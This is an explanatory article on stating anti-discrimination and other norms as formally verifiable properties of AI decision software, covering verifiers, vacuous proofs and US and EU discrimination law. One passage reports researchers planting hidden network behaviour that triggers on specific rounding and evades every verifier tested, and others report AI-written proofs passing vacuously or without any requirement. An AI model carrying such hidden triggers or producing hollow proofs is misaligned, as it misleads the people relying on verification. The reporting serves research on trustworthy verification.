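# Stating Ethical and Legal Constraints on AI Decisions as Verifiable Properties

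## What a formal property is and what proving one shows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves in a stated way. Chip designers have relied on it for decades, and over roughly the past decade researchers have built tools that apply it to neural networks, the trained functions behind most current AI. A smaller group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers wants to apply it to legal and ethical requirements, such as the bans on lending discrimination and on attacking civilians. They write each requirement as a formula and try to prove that the AI system never violates it.

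The advantage of a proof over a test is that it covers every input the formula ranges over, including those nobody thought of, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. But proving that a system satisfies the formula does not show that the formula preserves the meaning of the law or moral rule.

A *norm* is a legal or ethical requirement as people state it, before anyone formalizes it. A *formal property* is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false of a model of that system. A *certificate* is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated error, that a system has a formal property.

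### Specifications and verifiers

A lender might use software to decide on loan applications. Mathematically, the software is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* (age, income, existing debts and so on) and returns "approve" or "decline". *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) treats decision programs in general this way. The definition is the same whether a person wrote the rules or a learning algorithm produced them from past data.

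A *specification* consists of an assumption about the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Programmers call these the precondition and the postcondition. With *P* for the assumption and *Q* for the requirement, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form:

for every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*)).

In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, a network takes five measurements describing the distance and angles between two aircraft and their speeds, and returns one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. The software's designers wrote nine properties for it. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The formal version expresses the assumption about the other aircraft as a range for each of the five measurements,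 and the requirement as a constraint on the output.

A *verifier* is a program that takes the function and the specification and searches for a *counterexample*, meaning an input that meets the assumption and breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the property is false, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. Often it can do neither and returns "unknown" or runs out of time, so the lender still doesn't know whether the property holds.

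Verifiers differ in how far one can trust a positive result and in how often they deliver one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two terms for these differences. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. A more useful program, which searches for counterexamples for a while and returns "true" if it finds none, is also complete and unsound. An audit that tests a lender's software on a thousand invented applicants and reports "no violations found" works the same way. Any violation such an audit finds is real, but it may well miss every violation in a lender's software.

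*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools entered in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It still fails fairly often to settle harder problems. The designer of one benchmark ran it on 60,000 queries about whether tiny changes to an image could alter how six networks classified it, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries, about 5% of the total, and on 14% of those for one of the networks.

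A verification method can be sound even if the program that implements it has bugs. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, which fairly reflects how much worse a false proof is than no proof. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and a tool in early development had 955.

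Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input. When a tool reports that no counterexample exists, the reader has to trust the tool, unless it also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so most certificates for neural networks today still depend on trusting the verifier's code.

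### One applicant, two applicants, a population

Norms about decisions lead to formal properties of different shapes, and the shape determines what a verifier needs and what a violation looks like.

"No loan to anyone under 18" is a *one-run property* because each decision can be checked without looking at any other. The assumption is that the applicant is under 18, and the requirement is that *f* returns "decline". A counterexample is a single approved application from someone under 18, such as a 17-year-old with a high income.

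The rule "two applicants who differ only in sex get the same answer" is a *two-run property*. If the software declines a woman, a checker can't tell from her file alone whether it broke the rule, and has to run the software again on the same file with the sex changed and compare the answers. The formula therefore covers pairs of applications: for every *x* and *x′* that agree on everything except sex, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*), where *f* gives the software's answer. A counterexample is a pair of such applications that get different answers.

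Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs of a system *hyperproperties*. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word in 2008, but *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) traces the idea to computer security in the early 1980s. Security engineers wanted to guarantee that an observer without clearance sees the same thing whatever a user with clearance does. A requirement that a loan decision be the same whatever the applicant's sex has the same structure, with sex in place of the secret actions and the decision in place of what the observer sees.

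Two-run properties are harder to prove because the verifier has to search over pairs of inputs. If one application has ten numbers, a pair has twenty. Until recently, the tools also had no direct way to state these properties. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying what a neural network verifier should check, allowed only one network with one input. People worked around this by combining two copies of the network in one larger file, but as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the verified file was then no longer the one in use. The new version lets users declare a second network as equal to the first, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a specification in the new format.

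"The lender approves men and women at similar rates" is a *population property*. The *selection rate* of a group is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Albarghouthi and colleagues express the requirement as a ratio, which for this lender is

Pr[approve | woman] / Pr[approve | man] > 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the gap one is willing to tolerate. Say the lender approves everyone with an income above 30,000, and *ε* is 0.2. In a town where 60% of the men and 60% of the women earn that much, the ratio is 1 and the property holds. In a town where the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 0.67 and it fails. The function is the same in both towns. So a population property is never true of the software alone, and a proof of it needs a *population model*, a stated probability distribution over the people the system will decide about. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government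 agency publishing one, for instance from census data.

A violation of a population property is also harder to explain because it consists only of two rates that are too far apart, with no wrongly declined applicant or pair of applicants to point to.

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or an ethical rule forbids as a basis for decisions. A *proxy* is a permitted input, or a quantity computed from inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, college rank carries information about ethnicity in a hiring program that never reads ethnicity.

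### Vacuous truth

Suppose a restaurant manager reports that every customer who complained last week got a refund, but nobody complained last week. The report is true, and so is the report that the waiters insulted every customer who complained. Logicians call such statements *vacuously true*. A formal property is vacuously true if it holds only because the situation it is about cannot arise in the model.

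Any specification of the form "if *P*, then *Q*" can be proved trivially when the modelled inputs never satisfy *P*. Suppose the lender's engineers prove that the software never approves an applicant under 18, but they modelled the inputs on the company's web form, which accepts ages from 18 to 100. The verifier would report a proof even if the software lent to ten-year-olds, because no modelled applicant is under 18. If branch staff enter applications without using the web form, the proof is still correct for the modelled inputs, but it doesn't show that the software would reject an under-18 applicant at a branch.

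Vacuous passes are an old and common problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which any system satisfies vacuously if it never receives a request. They also cite IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where about a fifth of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new chip design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment.

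The IBM engineers worked with *model checkers*, tools that explore all the states a system can reach. The simplest remedy is to run the check again with part of the formula, "is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", replaced by something impossible. If the property still passes, the first result didn't depend on the acknowledgment, and the engineer knows to look for the missing requests. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents that borrows the concept, reports that commercial model checkers now do this as a standard step after a successful run.

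AI systems that write formal statements have made the check more urgent. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, had AI agents translate a reference work of mathematical formulas into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For one formula, an AI judge compared an English back-translation with the original and found it faithful. A later review of the proof found that the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. Their remedy, similar to the one for chips, is to replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the proof still works.

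A proof that includes no requirement is similar to a vacuous proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. For these programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination but had proved nothing general about whether they compute the right answer, which the 99.1% figure alone does not reveal.

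### From the norm to the deployed system

Between a norm and a working system lie several translations. For the rule about minors they might run as follows.

1. The norm: lenders should not load children with debt.
2. The legal or ethical test: a lender breaks the rule if the borrower is under 18 on the day of signing.
3. The formula: for every *x*, if age(*x*) < 18, then *f*(*x*) = decline.
4. The model: a file that holds the function *f*, together with assumptions about which inputs can occur.
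5. The deployed system: the web form, the database, the server that runs the function, and the staff who can override it.

A proof establishes that the formula is true of the model. This covers only the link between items 3 and 4, and the other links need other kinds of evidence.

The model that a verifier checks differs from the software that runs. Verifiers take a copy of the network in a standard file format, and many of them reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Szász and colleagues show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in the less precise 32-bit format. They then built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only when it detects a particular way of rounding or ordering the sums, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so an honest lender has less to fear, but because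 of rounding, an applicant exactly at the cut-off could still be approved on one server and refused on another. Roy and colleagues still allow exact-number reasoning in their standard because so many tools depend on it, but whoever writes a verification question must now permit it explicitly.

The model also stands for a piece of the world. The rule about people under 18 becomes a formula about a number in a column headed "age". If applicants lie about their birthdays, the software can satisfy the formula in every case and still lend to children. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar picked up the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the programs in such warning systems correct should not reassure people, because a proof doesn't establish how the model relates to the world.

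*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) runs into the same limit with ethical rules. Its program compares possible actions by the rules each would violate, and one of the rules forbids manipulating people. Another component has to decide whether a message is manipulative. If that component gets it wrong, the program's choice is formally correct but ethically bad. A claim that a property has been proved therefore needs to state the formula and model used in the proof. Where both are right, a proof rules out failures that no amount of testing could exclude.

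The formula can also fail to match the test. The formula above uses the applicant's age when the software runs, while the test uses the age at signing. If an applicant turns 18 in between, the formula requires the software to refuse a loan that the lender could lawfully have made. Vempaty and colleagues give a sense of how common such errors are when a machine writes the specification. They ran hidden tests on programs that a verifier had accepted and whose postconditions referred to a separate statement of the task. On one benchmark 11.5% failed, and on another 14.8%. Requirements that are too weak are a likely cause, though some of the failures may have other causes. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

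The remaining step, from the norm to the test, involves no computation. Drechsler and Plump write that formalization exposes disagreement about values but cannot settle it, and some critics object to putting norms into formulas at all. The rule about minors is easy to turn into a test because the law supplies an age and a date. A ban on discrimination is harder because the law contains more than one test for it, and software can pass one and fail another.

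## Reading discrimination law before choosing a property

American and European discrimination law each contain two main tests. The first concerns the reason for a decision, so an employer may not reject an applicant because she is a woman. Rejecting her for that reason is called *disparate treatment* in the US and *direct discrimination* in Europe. The second test concerns effects. A rule that looks neutral, such as a minimum height for warehouse staff, may shut out far more women than men. This is called *disparate impact* in the US and *indirect discrimination* in Europe, and the rule is lawful if the employer can justify it.

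The tests require different formulas. A proof that hiring software gives the same answer when only the applicant's sex changes is relevant to the first test but almost irrelevant to the second, so someone has to read the test before choosing the property.

### Splitting a test into elements

Lawyers split a test into *elements*, the things a party must establish to win. How much of a test a formula can capture depends on what a programmer would need to write code that decides each element. An element is *computable* if the code can decide it from the records alone. It is *computable once a value is chosen* if somebody must first pick a number or a list, such as how large a gap counts. It is a *matter of judgement* if the parties have to argue the answer afresh in each case. Such elements usually contain an *evaluative term*, a word such as "justified" or "necessary" that nobody can apply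 without a value judgement.

| Test | Element | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Someone got a worse decision | Computable |
| | because of a protected attribute | Computable for the attribute's direct effect on the output; judgement for intent |
| US disparate impact | A particular practice causes a disparity | Computable once someone chooses the measure, the comparison group and the size of gap |
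| | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Judgement |
| | An equally effective alternative has less impact | Computable once someone chooses the measures and the range of alternatives |
| EU direct discrimination | Someone got less favourable treatment | Computable in most cases |
| | on grounds of a protected attribute | Computable for the attribute itself; judgement for most proxies |
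| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Computable once a value is chosen, but courts choose it case by case |
| | The rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim | Judgement |

The first question is whether the law applies at all. This is often easy to compute because many statutes list the attributes they protect. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Unfair treatment on other grounds can fall outside the law. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, as in 4A. An apartment number is not a protected attribute, so the surcharge may be legal under discrimination law even though it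 looks arbitrary.

### Disparate treatment

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" a protected attribute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, cites the Supreme Court's reading of "because of" as but-for causation, which means that the decision would have been different without the attribute. The two-run property from the previous section closely matches this test for software that takes sex as an input.

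*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 US enforcement actions, one of which would have been easy to state as a verifiable property. In that case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. If the allegation was right, two applications from 57-year-olds that differed only in sex would have been a counterexample.

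According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), disparate treatment under US law requires either intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Most software doesn't classify people this explicitly, so intent matters. Suppose two lenders run identical software that marks down certain postcodes. One lender picked the postcodes to keep out Black applicants, and the other's learning algorithm found them in repayment data. The first has committed disparate treatment and the second probably hasn't, but no property of the input-output function can distinguish them, because the two programs return the same output on every input.

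### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Supreme Court found this unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case that goes to trial now has three steps:

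1. The complainant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step looks like a population property, but someone has to choose the population. In *Wards Cove* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly non-white, while its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that these figures alone did not make a case, because the complainant must identify the practice that produced them. A formula for the first step should therefore compare groups among the people the software screens, rather than across the whole workforce, which results from everything the employer does.

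Someone also has to choose how large a gap counts. The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their *four-fifths rule*, one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's if it is less than 80% of the other group's rate. This is the ratio from the previous section with *ε* set to 0.2.

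Say an employer hires 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so the employer fails the rule. A larger employer that hires 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women has the same ratio. The evidence against the larger employer is much stronger, though, as a standard significance test shows. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and an overall rate *p*, the test statistic is

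*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ).

For the small employer, *z* is 0.10/0.067, or about 1.5. If men and women had the same chance of being hired, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time (a p-value of 0.14). Hiring two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8. For the large employer, *z* is about 4.7 and the p-value is about 0.000003, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

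The rule also allows gaps that are almost certainly real. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.94 and passes easily, although the difference has a p-value of about 0.00002. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones. The rule can also miss large differences in refusal rates when selection rates are high. If a landlord accepts 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, although the second group is five times as likely to be refused.

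A significance test can't simply replace the four-fifths rule, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Chien and colleagues report that courts generally want statistical significance, a gap large enough to matter in practice, and evidence that the challenged practice caused it. The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". So a certificate that the ratio stays above 0.8 for a stated population is useful evidence, but neither that certificate nor a ratio of 0.75 establishes whether the software is lawful.

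Investigators often use regression to compare applicants who are alike in legitimate respects. New York's financial regulator did this when customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The method requires a list of legitimate factors, and adding income to that list can make a gap between men and women disappear. Regression can't determine whether income belongs on the list, which is a question about the business and the law.

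The second step explicitly requires much the same judgment. Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity". An employer can compute how well its software predicts job performance, but somebody still has to decide whether the predictions are accurate enough to justify the disparity, and whether the software predicts the right thing.

### The less discriminatory alternative

Step three is about models other than the one on trial. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, write it as a formula. Let *f*\* be the contested model, *L* its average prediction error and Δ the difference between two groups' average scores. A less discriminatory alternative is a model *f*, of a size and with training data the employer could have used, such that

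*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) and Δ(*f*) < Δ(*f*\*) − *δ*,

where *δ* is the improvement the complainant claims is possible.

The complainant claims that such an *f* exists and can prove it with one example. The opposite claim, that the employer's model is already the least discriminatory at its level of accuracy, covers every model the employer could have built. Failing to find an alternative doesn't prove that claim, just as failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a property. Under Title VII the employer doesn't have to prove it, because the complainant bears the burden at this step and loses if she can't show an alternative.

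Chien and colleagues point to research in which models with nearly the same accuracy produced quite different disparities, which gives some reason to expect that less discriminatory alternatives exist. But a job applicant can rarely afford to train an alternative to a large commercial model, and employers tend to protect the model and its training data as trade secrets.

Cen and colleagues get around this problem by using the *Pareto frontier*, the lowest error that any model of a given size can reach at each level of disparity. If the contested model lies well above the frontier, a model with lower error at the same disparity is possible, even if nobody has trained one. Mapping the frontier directly would require training many large models, so they derived a formula that bounds it from above. The complainant trains small models, as few as seven, to estimate the formula's unknown constants,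 and then extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. She needs the employer to provide the model's size, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the other features carry no information about group membership. Under that assumption there are no proxies, so a model can produce a gap only by using the protected attribute directly. In most real disputes, the model never sees race and the gap comes from proxies. The paper argues that this should make no difference to the best possible models, and its formula held up in simulations that broke some of the theorem's conditions, but the data were synthetic. The method therefore gives an estimate rather than a certificate. Its inventors don't know how courts will receive it, but suggest that it could at least support a request for access to the model.

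Even a perfect map of the frontier would cover only models. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, point out that the alternative may be to stop using an algorithm. If structured interviews would pick equally good staff with less disparity, they count as an alternative even if no neural network can do the same.

### When a proxy counts as the protected attribute

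European law on direct discrimination differs from disparate treatment in two ways that matter to engineers. Intent is irrelevant, and a defendant generally cannot justify the treatment. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims. Legislators have made some exceptions. For example, British lenders and insurers may use age to price risk.

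Whether a criterion counts as direct or indirect discrimination matters a great deal, because good reasons don't justify direct discrimination. Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't rule out direct discrimination, because courts treat some proxies as the attribute itself. For example, they treat pregnancy as sex, and marriage as sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. A credit score that rewards marriage in such a country therefore discriminates directly.

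Weerts and colleagues draw two conditions from the case law. The proxy must be "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, which they call *proxy capacity*, and it must significantly influence the worse treatment, which they call *proxy use*. The next section covers formal definitions of use, but whether a proxy is inextricably linked to the attribute is first a legal question.

UK courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. The classic case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age didn't, and it didn't matter that older men got in free.

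The correspondence between sex and having to pay appears only when one compares people of the same age, so the property has to be about pairs: no woman pays where a man of her age swims free, and some men pay where a woman of their age does not. The simpler formula "for every *x*, if *x* has to pay, *x* is a man" is false, because women under 60 also paid. Choosing what to hold fixed is part of the legal reasoning, and that choice has to be specified in the property given to a verifier.

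The EU's Court of Justice is less strict about exact correspondence. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. The correspondence isn't exact, because some people wear large signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases share a deterministic, rather than statistical, link between the criterion and the protected characteristic. The man at the pool, for example, would have reached retirement age if he had been a woman. Postcode and ethnicity are often correlated without any such link, so a lender's rule that uses postcodes normally falls under indirect discrimination, where the lender can try to justify it.

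They use a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census to show what statistics can contribute. One column records each person's relationship to the householder. Of those listed as "husband", 19,715 are men and one is a woman, and of those listed as "wife", 2,328 are women and three are men. A model that uses these two values is in effect using sex. Yet the column's overall association with sex is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because values such as "own child" include many people of both sexes. An audit that checks only the overall association could miss the link.

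In the same data, all 23 people from Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The statistical match is perfect, but a court would probably not accept country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. The sample is tiny, and in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the Court of Justice refused to presume that everyone from one country has one ethnic origin. A search for proxies can therefore produce a list of possible proxies for a lawyer to review. Weerts and colleagues warn developers not to treat a clean result as proof that the model doesn't discriminate.

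The but-for question can also produce false positives. A British employee lost her job after a romantic relationship with her manager broke down, and argued that she would have kept it had she been a man. The tribunal accepted that her sex was part of the background but found that the break-up was the reason. A program that only checks whether changing the attribute changes the outcome would have flagged the case.

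### Indirect discrimination and justification

A complainant in an indirect discrimination case must show that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The decision-maker can then defend the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, calls these standards open-ended and often hard to apply.

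Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known argument against turning EU discrimination law into code in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). In the case law of the Court of Justice, they found no consistent threshold for how large a disparity must be. Judges also decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with and what evidence to accept. They argue that this flexibility is deliberate, and that a developer who fixes a number in advance takes over a decision that belongs to the court. They propose that developers report a standard statistical measure, the disparity between groups after taking legitimate factors into account, and leave judges to interpret it.

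*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position in describing a monitoring tool that lawyers and engineers designed for a European job platform. The team uses metrics to find risks, since a system can look fair on a given metric and still lose in court, or look unfair but be lawful because the employer has a justification.

Sargeant and Magnusson show how much one can formalize without a threshold. They work mainly with UK law, which resembles EU law here, and begin with ordinary decision theory. A lender estimates the probability *p̂*(*y*|*x*) that an applicant with features *x* will have outcome *y*, such as default. It attaches a utility *u*(*y*, *a*) to each outcome and action, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

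*a*\* = argmaxₐ Σᵧ *u*(*y*, *a*) *p̂*(*y*|*x*).

Discrimination can enter in two places. If the lender values an equally profitable loan less because the borrower is Black, it is in *u*. If the model overestimates Black borrowers' risk, it is in *p̂*. For the second case they define the model's error as ε = *p̂*(*y*|*x*) − *p*(*y*|*x*ᵗʳᵘᵉ), the estimated probability minus the true one, and propose a property they call *conditional estimation parity*:

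E[ε | *x*ₚ, *x*ₗ] = E[ε | *x*ₗ],

where *x*ₚ is the protected attribute and *x*ₗ stands for the legitimate features. Among applicants with the same legitimate features, the average error must not depend on the group.

Suppose that men and women with the same income and debts both default 10% of the time, and the model predicts 10% for men and 14% for women. The errors are 0 and 4 percentage points, so the property fails. If these women really did default 14% of the time, the same predictions would satisfy the property but violate a rule requiring equal predictions. A lender therefore violates the property because of its model's errors, not because of real differences in risk. The property can't test for direct discrimination, which can be unlawful even when the difference in risk is real.

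Nobody observes true probabilities, so someone has to assume them or argue for them, as Sargeant and Magnusson's case study shows. A Finnish bank refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system used his sex, first language, age and place of residence, and awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people like him. It didn't consider his income. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the prohibition with a conditional fine.

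The Tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, then assessed each input separately. It rejected the use of sex because the law forbids it, and the man would have received the credit had he been a woman. It rejected place of residence because the bank had no evidence that it showed anything about an individual's ability to repay. It rejected first language because using it divided applicants along ethnic lines without a good enough reason. It also rejected age in this case, though it thought using age might be acceptable for young people with little credit history.

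Only the finding about sex resembles running a verifier. The other findings depended on who had to produce evidence and whether a reason was good enough. Sargeant and Magnusson say that the scoring system violated conditional estimation parity, but they take the true risks from the Tribunal's view that there should be no legitimate difference between the language groups, so their formula relies on a judgement the Tribunal had already made. They also treat sex as lying outside the true model of default because the law bans its use, but a legal ban can't change whether sex predicts repayment. Their framework is more useful as a guide for the people building a model. It requires them to state what they are predicting, why they include each input and where the errors fall, and a court applying the proportionality test will ask about all of these.

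### Correcting a disparity can be unlawful

An engineer who finds a disparity may want to remove it by adjusting the software for one group. Say a test has a pass mark of 70, which 40% of men and 30% of women reach. Lowering the mark for women to 66 might bring their rate up to 40%. The selection rates would then be equal, but a woman with 68 points would pass while a man with the same score and an otherwise identical file would fail. That pair is a counterexample to the two-run property. For employment tests in the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex outright.

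Less direct corrections can also fail in court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on promotion exams. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

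The Office of Legal Counsel now takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Read literally, that covers an employer who picks one of two equally accurate models because it narrows a racial gap, which is what employers are expected to do at the third step of a disparate impact case. Scholars disagree about how far software may take race into account to reduce disparities, and the answer may depend on whether race is used to build the software or to make individual decisions.

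UK law is also strict, since direct discrimination has no general defence and benign motives don't excuse it. But Sargeant and Magnusson note that UK law has no general ban on considering a protected attribute. A model may be able to use one lawfully if this makes it more accurate and nobody is treated less favourably as a result, although UK authorities have given no guidance on this.

### The law in late 2026

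US federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, but the statute has not changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize" disparate-impact enforcement. In September the EEOC moved to end its investigations of disparate-impact complaints, the National Law Review reports. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money without inviting public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

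The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion declares the EEOC's 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional and reinterprets Title VII to prohibit only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection tests would count as job related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. On this reading, a disparity computed by a program is evidence about the employer's motives and no longer a harm that the employer must justify.

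The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out, and courts may reject it. Private complainants and state agencies can still bring disparate impact cases under Title VII. The EEOC has also proposed to rescind the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. But experts quoted by the human resources association SHRM advise employers to keep checking their selection rates, partly because an unexplained disparity can also help prove intentional discrimination.

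Some states and cities have their own rules. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Colorado went furthest in 2024 with a duty of "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. No formula over a model's outputs could have captured that standard. In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with one that Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes as narrower. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as new Californian rules on automated decisions. Colorado's implementing rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses could not rely on the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

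In the EU, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to look for discriminatory bias, reduce it and monitor the system in use, though He and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to design the monitoring. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but that summer legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The delay doesn't affect discrimination law, so a European bank that scored customers by sex and first language today would face the same objections as the Finnish one.

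## Stating that a decision does not use a protected attribute or a proxy for it

"We do not use race" is about the simplest promise a lender can make about its software, and it is easy to formalize. Write *a* for the protected attribute and *x* for all the other information about an applicant. The two-run rule about sex from the first section then becomes the general *non-use property*:

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*) for all *x*, *a* and *a′*.

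If the software reads the attribute, this is a real requirement. A verifier has to search for an applicant whose answer depends on it, and the next section covers tools that do this for neural networks. If the software doesn't read the attribute, the proof takes two lines:

1. The output depends on *x* alone, so there is a function *g* with *f*(*x*, *a*) = *g*(*x*) for every *a*.
2. Therefore *f*(*x*, *a*) = *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*).

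The proof works whatever *g* computes, even for a lender that approves only people from three white suburbs. The property compares two runs that differ in the attribute, but this software receives the same input both times, so the property is vacuously true. Researchers call leaving the attribute out *blindness*. Tschantz (2022) reports in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that few of them support it, because a learning algorithm can often reconstruct the attribute from the remaining inputs.

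### A hiring program that never reads ethnicity

Albarghouthi and colleagues describe a hiring program simple enough to analyze by hand. It reads the rank of the applicant's college (a lower number is better) and the applicant's years of work experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. A graduate of the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience.

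The population model draws each applicant's details from normal distributions. College rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and experience has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the model adds 5 to their college rank. The model is simplified and gives some applicants negative years of experience, but it is enough to compute the selection rates.

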